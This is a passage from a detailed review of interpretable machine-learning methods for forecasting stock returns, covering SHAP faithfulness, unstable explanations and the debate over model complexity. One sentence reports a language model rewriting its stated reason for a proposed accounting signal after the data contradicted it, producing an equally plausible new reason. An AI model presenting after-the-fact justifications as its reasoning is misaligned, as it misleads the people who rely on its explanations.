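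On US stocks from 1981 to 2020, the model first split companies by whether their latest earnings surprise ranked in the bottom 40%. It then split both groups at the 20th percentile of trading volume. A committee can see in the diagram that the two variables interact: thinly traded stocks had higher returns than the rest among companies with better surprises, but lower returns among companies with poor ones.

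The best group earned 2.46% a month above Treasury bills. It held about 112 companies with better earnings surprises, trading volume in the bottom fifth, high book value for their industry and high profitability. A manager can see from the low trading volume that a large fund could not buy much. Two other groups held about 2,700 stocks, over half the total, and their returns followed the market closely, so the tree does little to separate most companies from one another.

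The annual Sharpe ratio was 6.37 for one tree and 15.63 for twenty trees combined, but these ratios were measured on the same data used to grow the trees. Cong and colleagues also grew trees on one half of the period and tested them on the other, and they report ratios above 3. They ran this test in both directions, though an investor could only have used trees grown on the earlier half to trade in the later one.

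Instrumented principal components with five factors, a strong competitor among the factor models in the study, left a significant part of the average return unexplained in seven of the ten groups. That comparison gives the tree an advantage, because Cong and colleagues had chosen the groups for their high Sharpe ratio in the same data.

A reader can follow almost everything in a single tree except why the best portfolio weights are what they are. Twenty trees are harder to read because they contain 180 splits and each tree is grown to complement the earlier ones. Trees grown separately on data from 1981–2000 and 2001–2020 also had different structures, although a test on many random samples repeatedly selected earnings surprises, trading volume and industry-adjusted book-to-market.

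In simulations where they knew the true characteristics, Cong and colleagues found that the tree's first few splits usually identified them, especially when the signal was strong. When some true characteristics were missing from the data, the tree chose redundant or useless ones more often. So a reader can see that the tree splits on trading volume, but volume may be a proxy for something that nobody measured.

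### Penalising steep responses

Kapetanios and Kempf keep the neural network and change what it minimises during training:

squared forecast errors + p × size of the derivatives

The derivatives are the same gradients that other researchers use to rank inputs. The strength of the penalty is set by p. In a linear model the derivatives are the coefficients, so the penalty becomes the usual one on large coefficients. In a network it discourages sharp responses to changes in the inputs, and one version can reduce a characteristic's influence to zero.

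As a side effect, this form of the penalty pushes the model towards a linear one, which is part of why the model becomes easier to read. Suppose returns follow the earlier model of momentum and volatility, 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v + 0.6mv, plus noise. With plentiful data and a penalty of 0.5 times the average squared derivatives, the best coefficients are 0.27 for momentum, 0.13 for volatility and 0.30 for the interaction. The separate effects shrink by a third, but the interaction shrinks by half because it appears in both derivatives.

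Kapetanios and Kempf tested ten networks on US stocks from 1980 to 2020, and all ten beat five linear benchmarks out of sample. One of their measures, cross-sectional R², shows how well a model accounts for stocks' average returns. With 103 characteristics, it was 16.12% for a network with a derivative penalty and 0.92% for one with no penalty. With 49 hand-picked characteristics, the derivative penalty gave 15.83%, only about 1.1 times the result without a penalty, and an ordinary penalty on the network's weights gave 17.20%. The ordinary penalty also gave a higher R² for monthly forecasts, 0.12% compared with 0.09% for the derivative penalty.

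The derivative penalty therefore helped most when nobody had narrowed down the inputs. It may appeal to practitioners because it lets them control how strongly the network responds to each input. For example, a firm could penalise only the response to last month's return, because that signal is expensive to trade. The network is still opaque, and a manager has to interpret it through its derivatives, stock by stock.

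### Forecasting through analysts' opinions

A bottleneck makes the forecast depend only on a few quantities with familiar names. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) chose nine measures of stock analysts' views, including their earnings forecasts, how much those forecasts differ, and changes in their recommendations. They reason that analysts already filter a lot of information for what matters to a company's value.

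The model has two parts. A network with two hidden layers takes 114 company characteristics and a summary of the economy, and estimates the nine measures. It doesn't see the analysts' actual figures for the company. A linear equation then turns the nine estimates into a return forecast, so a manager can multiply out nine terms. Training minimises

return error + λ × error in matching the analysts

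With λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, and a higher λ ties the nine estimates more closely to their names.

The data cover 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023, with forecasts tested from 2013 to 2022. The out-of-sample R² depended heavily on how far ahead the model was forecasting:

| Forecast horizon | Ordinary network (λ = 0) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.72% | 0.41% | −0.03% |
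| 3 months | 3.37% | 3.35% | 3.95% |
| 6 months | 4.34% | 6.56% | 5.95% |
| 12 months | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy at one month and improved it at six and twelve months. Kim and colleagues attribute this to analysts mostly forecasting several quarters to a year ahead. A portfolio based on the annual forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.44 with λ = 0.3, compared with 1.10 for the ordinary network. After trading costs of 0.75%, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 0.77.

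The R² of 10.46% probably overstates how well the model predicts. A separate network, an autoencoder, summarizes the economy by compressing 123 economic variables into 32 numbers, and Kim and colleagues chose 32 after comparing out-of-sample results. The R² was −7.86% with 8 numbers, 3.70% with 16, and 4.44% with 64. The test also covers only ten years of annual returns, which is a short period.

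Much of the model is still opaque, including the network that produces the nine estimates and the autoencoder. Without the autoencoder's summary, the annual R² fell below zero at moderate and high values of λ. Kim and colleagues plotted the summary over time and found that the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009 stood apart, so it tracks the economy. The plot doesn't show why the summary helps to forecast individual stocks.

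### Whether the labels mean what they say

The nine terms are useful to a manager only if "analysts' earnings forecast" really means analysts' earnings forecast. Kim and colleagues provide two kinds of evidence, for λ = 1. One is how closely each estimate matched the analysts' figures out of sample. The other is a pair of regressions of annual returns on the nine measures, using the analysts' real figures in one and the model's estimates in the other. Five of the nine are shown here, with t-statistics in brackets:

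| Label | Match with analysts (R²) | Coefficient, real figures | Coefficient, model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | 71% | −0.02 (−1.6) | 0.32 (4.5) |
| Disagreement among forecasts | 39% | 0.01 (0.6) | −0.63 (−4.9) |
| Analyst value | 35% | 0.01 (0.9) | −0.14 (−2.8) |
| Change in forecast and accrual | 5% | 0.04 (8.6) | 0.38 (1.5) |
| Change in recommendation | −0.2% | 0.03 (11.5) | −3.91 (−6.7) |

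The last label is wrong because the estimate doesn't track changes in recommendations. Yet the estimate has a large and significant coefficient, with the opposite sign to the coefficient on the real figures. A manager who told a client that the fund avoids companies after upgrades would be describing something the model doesn't do. Even a network trained only to match analysts reached an R² of just 0.02% on this measure, so the inputs seem to contain almost no information about it.

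Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise users to trust a coefficient only when the estimate also matches its label well. By that standard, earnings per share is the safest of the nine labels. But at λ = 0.3, where the annual forecasts were best, its match was only 51%, and the average over all nine was 16%.

A good match may not be enough to show that the labels are accurate either. The analysts' real figures explained 0.40% of the variation in annual returns, while the model's estimates of them explained 8.35%. Both results come from training data, which favours the estimates because the model had learned from those returns. Even so, if the estimates contained only the information their labels describe, they should not explain about twenty times as much of the variation as the real figures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has removed the noise and bias from analysts'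 opinions. Alternatively, most of the forecasting power could come from the part of each estimate that does *not* match the analysts' figures, which would make the labels misleading even where the match is close. Forecasting returns with estimates from a network trained only to match the analysts could help to settle this. Kim and colleagues trained such a network, and its average match was 30%, but they did not report how well its estimates forecast returns.

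### Rules written by language models

Some recent systems use pricing rules written in ordinary sentences. A language model extracts signals from the transcript of a company's earnings call, and the system then searches for the signals and rules that best explain the share price's reaction. In a test limited to information available at the time of the announcement, the best systems explained close to 20% of the variation in returns around earnings announcements, compared with 8% for standard benchmarks. Running the test in real time also prevents a language model from using outcomes that were in its training data. These figures measure how well the systems explain a price move as it happens, so they can't be compared with the R² of a forecast for the following month or year.

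If one of the rules is that shares fall when managers become vaguer about next year's orders, an investment committee could discuss it without technical help. The opaque step is the language model's judgement that a particular earnings call was vague. Unlike with a neuron, though, a sceptical analyst can read the transcript and disagree.

A written rule tends to come with a written reason, which deserves less trust than the rule. The language model that proposed accounting signals for Liu, Liu and colleagues rewrote its reason when the data contradicted it, and the new reason was just as easy to read.

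## Whether the explanations are true to the model

A firm that trades on an opaque network's forecasts has to trust the credits or the surrogate model used to explain them. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network arrives at its forecasts. Rudin argued that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the limits of current techniques. Some of these faults are serious for an investment manager, but asking a more precise question mostly resolves others.

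### Correlated inputs

Stock characteristics overlap heavily. A stock near its highest price of the past year, for example, has usually had high returns over that year too. With inputs like these, SHAP credits depend on how the analyst fills in the inputs that the calculation leaves open. There are two common ways:

- Interventional SHAP draws them from all stocks, whatever the values of the fixed inputs.
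- Conditional SHAP draws them only from stocks that share the fixed values.

Suppose the forecast in percent is 0.5 + 0.4m. The model doesn't use volatility v at all, but v has a correlation of 0.5 with momentum m. Both scores are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so this correlation means that three quarters of high-volatility stocks also have high momentum. Their average momentum score is 0.5 and their average forecast is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. For a stock with both scores at +1, the two versions use these averages:

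| Inputs fixed at the stock's values | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Momentum only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Volatility only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the interventional column, momentum adds 0.4 in either order and volatility adds nothing, so the credits are 0.4 and 0. In the conditional column, momentum adds 0.4 if it comes first. If volatility comes first, it adds 0.2 and leaves 0.2 for momentum. The conditional credits are therefore 0.3 for momentum and 0.1 for volatility, so volatility gets a quarter of the total even though the model does not use it.

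In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an example of this kind to argue that the conditional version is wrong. Rozenfeld (2024) agrees in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, and shows that conditional SHAP in effect treats each correlated input as a cause of the other.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each version is correct for a different question. Interventional SHAP shows how the forecast changes when one input is changed and the rest are held fixed. Changing volatility has no effect on the forecast. Conditional SHAP shows how much a person learns about the forecast from the value of an input. Someone who knows only that a stock is volatile should expect a forecast of 0.7 instead of 0.5, so volatility is informative even though the model never uses it.

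They tested both interventional and conditional SHAP. In a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when interventional SHAP had chosen the inputs. In the second test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes that the regression had dropped.

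A risk manager who wants to know what the network uses should therefore choose interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP would be useful to a fund that has promised not to bet on industries. Even if the network never sees a company's industry, its forecasts may differ by industry because its inputs do, and conditional SHAP would show this. Researchers often don't specify which version they used. According to Janzing and colleagues, the inventors of SHAP defined it conditionally but used the interventional calculation as an approximation, so most published credits are probably interventional.

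Interventional SHAP tests the model on stocks that cannot exist. For example, it may combine a price at its 52-week high with a loss of half the stock's value over the same year. No such stock appeared in the training data, so the network's forecast for it is close to arbitrary, but that forecast still affects how much credit each input receives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional SHAP in risk management for this reason. But as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, conditional SHAP needs a good model of how all the inputs relate to one another. Such a model is hard to build for 94 characteristics. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts the interventional calculation to plausible combinations of inputs.

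Correlation can also make an important input look weak, as *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes. Suppose a network uses four similar measures of momentum, each with a credit of 0.1, and company size, with a credit of 0.2. Size will rank first, although momentum has a total credit of 0.4. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues largely avoided this problem by crediting groups of related characteristics.

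### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree, for instance about which inputs mattered most or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

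Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. On a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

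Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For example, a linear forecast might be 0.5 + 0.4m + 0.2v, where m and v are momentum and volatility scores that average zero. For a stock with m = 0.1 and v = 0.9, gradients rank momentum first (0.4 against 0.2), while SHAP credits rank volatility first (0.18 against 0.04). Both rankings are correct, because a given change in momentum would move the forecast more, but volatility accounts for more of the gap between this stock's forecast and the average. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split, in which plain gradients agreed closely with smoothed gradients but disagreed strongly with integrated gradients, which measure contributions.

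The rest of the disagreement depends on the model. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) used simulated data with known effects and found that the methods often gave proportional results in simple cases, but diverged when effects were curved or when the inputs did not have a mean of zero. Researchers who study returns usually convert characteristics into ranks centred on zero, which removes the second cause.

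Some researchers try to remove the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective. *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026) ranks 150 characteristics, giving priority to those with high importance across several of the model's attention mechanisms. Agreement makes a report easier to defend, but methods that share a flaw will give the same wrong answer.

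### Explanations that change

Some explanations change even when the model and the stock stay the same, because the explanation method draws random samples. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, varied only the random numbers used to explain random forests. The feature rankings were least stable with shuffling and more stable with LIME and SHAP. Averaging over more samples made the rankings more stable, but on three of four datasets they still varied after 1,000 repetitions.

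A small change in a stock's inputs can also change the explanation sharply. Suppose a network's forecast includes the term 0.5 × (m − 0.3) when the stock's momentum score, m, is above 0.3, and zero otherwise. If m moves from 0.29 to 0.31, the forecast rises by only 0.005 percentage points, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 0.5. Both gradients are correct, but a client who sees them reported a month apart will probably think something has gone wrong.

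Retraining is the bigger problem for a fund that refits its network every year. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On average, two runs of the neural network shared fewer than three of their top five inputs, while the boosted trees and random forests shared more than four. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, an average correlation of 0.909 between the rankings from different runs of a network. But that figure covers the whole ranking, and a committee mainly sees the top five inputs. The freight study shows that whole rankings can look similar because most inputs barely matter in any run.

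Noise in returns probably makes this worse. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) trained networks to rank stocks, using the seed only to choose which 60,000 of about 190,000 training examples each network saw. Over the same 125 trading days, the Sharpe ratios of the best and worst networks of one design differed by as much as 4.39. Networks that trade so differently probably also use their inputs differently. Each explanation may then be faithful to its own network, but it would be a mistake to present one of them as a description of the strategy.

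Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can avoid this when inputs are correlated. Suppose two equally good networks use two near-identical measures of momentum, but one relies more on the first measure and the other relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of the networks, unless it declares a tie. In tests that mostly used boosted trees, they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

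Their remedy is to average the importances over about 25 models and report ties where the order remains unclear. This suits funds that already trade the average forecast of several networks. Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of models needed to put two inputs in order:

number of models = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true gap in importance between the two inputs and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from run to run. With this many models, the order comes out wrong about 5% of the time. The usual ten networks are therefore enough only if Δ is more than about half of σ. A manager with ten networks can probably say that momentum matters more than dividend yield, but not which of two momentum measures matters more.

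### Why a credit can mislead about direction

The sign of a feature's credit can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the forecast, though managers and clients often read a positive credit for momentum as meaning that higher momentum would raise the forecast. Suppose a model's forecast in percent is m², with momentum scores spread evenly between −1 and +1. A stock with a score of 0.3 has a forecast of 0.09, compared with an average of 0.33, so momentum's SHAP credit is −0.24. The slope at that point is +0.6, so raising momentum would raise the forecast. With integrated gradients, the credit is +0.09 if the baseline is a score of 0 and −0.91 if it is −1.

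Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method whose credits add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats a sum of separate effects one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose a user looks only at the credit and has to decide whether the forecast rises or falls with an input near a particular stock. In the worst case,

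chance of recognising a rise + chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The proof uses the requirement that credits add up. Because a credit includes the difference from the baseline, it depends on how the model behaves far from the stock. A flexible model can change its behaviour there until the credit takes any value at all, while its behaviour near the stock stays the same.

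Because a worst case may not be typical, they also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves, the credit had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then retrained ten networks on each of eight datasets (five of tables, three of images) and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables.

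The result is probably less damaging for return models than it sounds. In a linear model, dividing an input's credit by the input's distance from its average gives the coefficient, and Chen, Pelger and Zhu found that their network was almost linear in each characteristic on its own. Interactions remain a problem because they can reverse the effect of momentum from one stock to the next. *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing* (Chen and Gao, 2024) reports a milder negative result for finance. It proposes properties that credits need to reflect risk correctly, and finds that neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients have all of them.

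As a simple alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and testing the model directly. A manager who wants to know how higher momentum would change a forecast can raise the momentum score, run the network again and compare the forecasts, which takes a fraction of a second. In their example, checking whether a forecast is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs at once takes about 20,000 runs. That is still quick for a network with 30,000 weights, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The manager also has to choose changes that a real stock could undergo.

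### Manipulated explanations

Someone who controls a model can sometimes make its explanations look harmless without changing how it treats real cases. Krishna and colleagues cite several demonstrations of this for LIME and SHAP, as well as research on whether misleading explanations can fool experts. A vendor selling forecasts has a reason to mislead in this way, as does an analyst whose bonus depends on the committee's approval, but a research team that explains its model only to itself has little reason to.

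In a milder version that requires no tampering, an analyst can try several methods, baselines and seeds, then show the committee whichever chart best matches the economic story. The firm can prevent this by fixing the method before anyone sees the results and giving a separate team enough access to the model to run its own tests.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check explanations more directly when they know what the model should have learned. Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, did this with the Heston model, a standard option-pricing model in which a stock's volatility moves at random. They generated 10,000 artificial sets of option prices, each expressed as 88 volatilities, and trained two networks to recover the five Heston parameters from each set.

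Finance theory predicts which options matter for each parameter. The starting level of variance, for example, should depend mainly on options that expire soon and have an exercise price close to the current stock price. SHAP identified those options as important in an ordinary fully connected network. The options LIME ranked as most important seemed randomly scattered, and its results could change each time it ran. In AlphaGalileo's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a press release on the study's journal publication, Brigo describes such local methods as often "unstable or financially unintuitive".

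This is good evidence for SHAP over LIME in that setting, but it isn't conclusive, because theory can show which inputs a good network should use but can't establish which ones a particular network does use. In a convolutional network, SHAP also gave weight to longer-dated options for the starting variance. Brigo and colleagues blamed the network, with some reason, since its average error for that parameter was 6.47%, compared with 1.07% for the other network. But when LIME failed to match the theory, they blamed LIME.

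The same difficulty affects simulated data generally. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) calculated the correct credit for each input from the equation that generated its data, but warned that a trained model may have learned something else. A return model almost certainly has, because the signal in returns is so weak. If an opaque model relied on redundant inputs, as the panel trees sometimes did in simulations, an explanation that named the true inputs would pass the test but misrepresent the model.

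Man and Chan simulated data with ten informative inputs, ten redundant inputs that combined the informative ones, and twenty inputs of pure noise. In one test, every method ranked the same redundant input first in all 100 runs. This stable ranking may have been faithful to the random forest, but the input was not used to generate the outcome.

### Training for stable explanations

Several researchers have tried to make the credits for return models more stable or to measure their uncertainty. *SHAP-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust Interpretability in Asset Pricing* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, perturbs the training data in directions given by the SHAP credits, so that the model learns to depend less on fragile inputs. It used US stocks from 1990 to 2024 and tested the model on 2020 to 2024. The variance of the credits fell by more than 90%, and the correlation between input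 rankings in different market conditions rose from 0.20 to 0.90.

Those are large gains, and the thesis reports no loss of predictive performance. However, the training also made the model rely less on momentum and more on volatility and recent losses, so the committee gets a steadier explanation of a different model. That may suit a fund whose clients dislike surprises, but it would be a bad result if momentum mattered more in some periods than in others, because a faithful explanation of a model that had learned this should change between periods.

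Other researchers leave the model unchanged and estimate how uncertain the credits are. Xiang (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refits the model on many resampled versions of the data and favours inputs whose credits are both large and consistent. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) provides a formal test based on squared gradients. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) tested each input's yearly contribution to the Sharpe ratio of statistical-arbitrage portfolios and found about 10% of the contributions significant at the 5% level. About 5% would have been significant by chance even if no input had contributed anything, so perhaps half of the significant results are false positives. Input-by-input explanations of a single year's performance therefore mostly describe noise.

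### What the model uses and what causes returns

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Users easily miss this, partly because the word "interventional" suggests an experiment on the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the number fed into an algorithm from the real property it measures, and interventional SHAP changes only the number, not the company itself.

Suppose a network forecasts higher returns for small companies, and a faithful explanation attributes 0.3 percentage points of a stock's forecast to the company's small size. The company still might not raise its expected return by paying out half its assets to become smaller. Investors may demand higher returns from small companies because their shares are expensive to trade, and small size may only be correlated with high trading costs. The network can forecast well without separating the effects of size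 and trading costs, and its weights wouldn't help an analyst separate them.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) extends Shapley values to include the indirect effects of one input through others. But the analyst has to supply at least part of the causal order, such as whether trading costs depend on size or the reverse. That knowledge has to come from economics or experiments, as would Lueck's hypothesis.

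The distinction affects what a manager can conclude when markets change. If a new trading system made small companies' shares cheap to trade, their extra return might disappear. The network would still add 0.3 points for small size until the firm refitted it, and the explanation would still be faithful.

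## Whether readable models give up returns

A manager who trades on a readable model doesn't need anyone to explain it afterwards, but may earn less. Rudin expects little or no loss on data like these, while Bryan Kelly of AQR expects a large one. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR's Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*, he opened a 2026 conference by quoting a textbook rule that statisticians should use "the smallest possible parameterizations". In his own research, he recommends nearly the opposite. AQR sells strategies that use machine learning, and Semyon Malamud, Kelly's co-author on most of the work below, is a consultant to the firm.

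### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast the monthly return of the whole US stock market with data from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 standard inputs, including the dividend yield, the Treasury-bill rate, inflation and last month's market return. They then turned these into as many as 12,000 predictors, called random Fourier features, two at a time:

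1. Draw a random weight for each input.
2. Multiply each input by its weight, add up the results and multiply the total by 2.
3. Take the sine and the cosine of that number.

Suppose there are only two inputs, a dividend yield of 0.5 and a bill rate of −1.0 (both rescaled), and their random weights are 0.3 and 1.2. The weighted sum is −1.05, and doubling it gives −2.1. The two features are the sine and cosine of that number, −0.86 and −0.50. Doing this 6,000 times with new weights each time gives 12,000 features.

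The features contain no new information, but a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth relation between the inputs and the return, including interactions. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer whose weights stay random. Only the last layer is fitted, by ridge regression, which minimises

squared forecast errors + z × sum of squared coefficients

A higher z means smaller coefficients. Kelly and colleagues refitted the model every month on the previous 12, 60 or 120 months, and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast.

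Fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 returns seems likely to overfit, and overfitting is a real problem when the number of predictors is close to the number of months. Suppose the market returned 1% in one month and −1% in the next, and two similar predictors had the values 1 and 1 in the first month and 1 and 0.9 in the second. The only coefficients that fit both returns exactly are −19 and 20. If the predictors are 1 and 1.2 in the third month, the forecast is an implausible 5%.

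With a third predictor, whose values are 1 and −1 in the first two months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the two returns. A ridge regression with a tiny penalty picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, about −0.02, 0.03 and 1.00. If the third predictor is 0.5 in the third month, the forecast is 0.5%. I chose numbers that make the improvement dramatic, but adding a predictor can never raise the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because the regression can always give the new predictor a coefficient of zero. Forecast errors therefore rise sharply when there are about as many predictors as months and fall as more are added, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

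Small coefficients only limit the damage, while the benefit is supposed to come from approximating the true relation more closely. Kelly and colleagues proved that, with the right penalty and under their assumptions, expected accuracy and the expected Sharpe ratio keep rising with the number of features. They conclude that an analyst "should always use the largest approximating model that she can compute".

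### The same inputs in a linear model

The largest model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47 with 12 months of training data and reduced its market holding before 14 of 15 recessions. The same study includes a readable alternative, a linear regression on the 15 original inputs. In the table, the information ratio is the average return that simple exposure to the market can't explain, divided by the volatility of that unexplained return.

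| Training window and model | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, linear, almost no penalty | −0.11 | −0.16 | −98.5 |
| 12 months, linear, strong penalty | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12 months, 12,000 features, strong penalty | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |
| 60 months, linear, strong penalty | 0.44 | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 60 months, 12,000 features, strong penalty | 0.42 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
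| 120 months, linear, strong penalty | 0.49 | 0.13 | −0.8 |
| 120 months, 12,000 features, strong penalty | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

With 12 months of data, nearly all the improvement came from the penalty. The extra 11,985 predictors added 0.01 to the Sharpe ratio. With longer windows, the linear model had the higher ratio.

The complex model still had milder worst months, and with the longer windows less of its return came from holding the market. With 12 months of data, its information ratio against the penalised linear strategy was 0.26 (t = 2.5). By the usual formula, the best mix of the two would have had a Sharpe ratio of √(0.46² + 0.26²), or about 0.53. That is a modest gain, and an investor would have needed hindsight to choose the mix.

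Kelly and colleagues also found that a forecast can make money even when its R² is negative. If every forecast has the right sign but is ten times too large, the R² is very poor, but the investor can correct for this by trading a tenth as much.

### Hundreds of thousands of factors

Didisheim, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues applied the idea to individual stocks. They turned 130 company characteristics into as many as 360,000 new ones, and for each new characteristic they built a factor, a portfolio that weights stocks by that characteristic. They then used ridge regression on the previous 360 months of data to find the mix of factors with the highest ratio of return to risk.

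In the September 2025 version of the paper, the largest model had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 3.7, compared with 0.8 for a standard six-factor model and 1.2 for a rival five-factor model. The largest model's pricing errors were about half as big as those of the other two.

Those two benchmarks use only a handful of characteristics, so part of the gap comes from the other 125 or so. In a fairer test, Didisheim and colleagues built a large set of nonlinear factors from only size, value, investment, profitability and momentum. The resulting Sharpe ratio was still more than twice that of the ordinary model using the same five characteristics. Compressing the large model into a smaller number of combined factors made it significantly worse.

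Under their theory, if a few dominant factors drove most returns, added complexity would stop improving performance once a model captured those few. Performance keeps rising with complexity only if returns depend on many weaker factors, which they think the data show.

Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, agree that the search should be wide but think the model should keep only a few factors. Their method, basis pursuit, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty both look for a mix of factors that would have returned exactly 1 in every training month. Suppose there is only one training month, in which factor A returned 1 and factor B returned 2. Ridge regression minimises the sum of the squared weights and holds 0.2 of A and 0.4 of B. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of their absolute values and holds 0.5 of B alone. In general, basis pursuit needs no more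 factors than there are training months.

With a very large number of candidate factors, more than Didisheim and colleagues had used, the selected factors gave higher Sharpe ratios than the full set. Their advantage came from higher average returns, while the full set mainly reduced volatility. But a committee would not find the smaller model much easier to read, because with 360 months of data it could contain up to 360 factors, each the cosine of a random mixture of characteristics.

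### Nagel's one-line version

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) accepts the market-timing results but thinks the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data.

His argument starts from algebra. When a regression has more predictors than observations, and almost no penalty, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's inputs are to today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

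exp(−2 × squared distance between their inputs)

Two months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.14.

This would be a sensible way to forecast with a century of data, because the model could find months in the distant past that resembled the present and average the returns that followed. With only 12 months of data, it has no distant past to search. The dividend yield and most of the other inputs change slowly, so the most similar month is nearly always a recent one. Recent returns therefore get the largest weights, which makes this a momentum strategy. When the inputs are volatile, even recent months differ greatly from the present, so all the weights shrink and the strategy invests less in the market.

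Nagel wrote down a simple rule with the same two properties:

forecast = (0.05 / variance of inputs) × (12/78 × latest return + 11/78 × the one before + … + 1/78 × the oldest of the twelve)

If the market has risen 1% in each of the last 12 months and the average variance of the inputs is 0.5, the forecast is 0.1%. If the variance doubles, the forecast halves.

He compared this rule with the 12,000-feature model on the actual data and in two artificial settings. In the first, he added a simulated component to market returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that had learned from the data should then have stopped following momentum. In the second, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in each input, which destroyed much of the inputs' predictive content but kept their persistence and volatility.

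| Information ratio | 12,000 features | Nagel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Artificial returns that reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Inputs with randomly flipped surprises | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The complex model kept following momentum when momentum lost money, and it did almost as well when its inputs were largely scrambled. In the actual data, accounting for the simple rule reduced the model's unexplained return by about two thirds, and the rest was not significant (t = 0.9). Nagel found the same mechanism with training windows of 60 and 120 months.

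If Nagel is right, a one-line rule explains the model with 12,000 unreadable coefficients and outperforms it. Feature attribution would have had trouble finding this rule, because only the latest of its 12 past returns is an input to the model. The others enter through the training data. A SHAP chart would instead have attributed the predictions to inputs such as inflation and the dividend yield, which mainly measured how recent a month was and how calm the period had been.

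The simple rule, volatility-timed momentum, isn't obviously a good investment either. Nagel constructed it after seeing what the complex model did, and both made nearly all their gains before the 1970s. He regards the rule's success in this historical sample as a coincidence.

Nagel's criticism applies only partly to the large factor models. They too would mostly pick up each stock's own recent returns if they were trained on 12 months of data. But Didisheim and colleagues trained their model on 360 months of data across thousands of stocks, so it has many distant cases to compare. Its Sharpe ratio was much higher than with 12 months, which Nagel takes as a sign that the model captures meaningful patterns.

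### The missing intercept and other objections

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the market-timing regression has no intercept, the constant term that lets a model forecast the average return when its features contain no information. The regression therefore has to use the features to reproduce the average. When Guo and colleagues centred the features to prevent this, the forecasting power disappeared.

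With an intercept, the model forecast best when the penalty was so strong that every other coefficient was practically zero. Its forecast was then essentially the average return over the training window. With a 12-month window, that average is a simple momentum signal, so this account is closer to Nagel's than it first appears.

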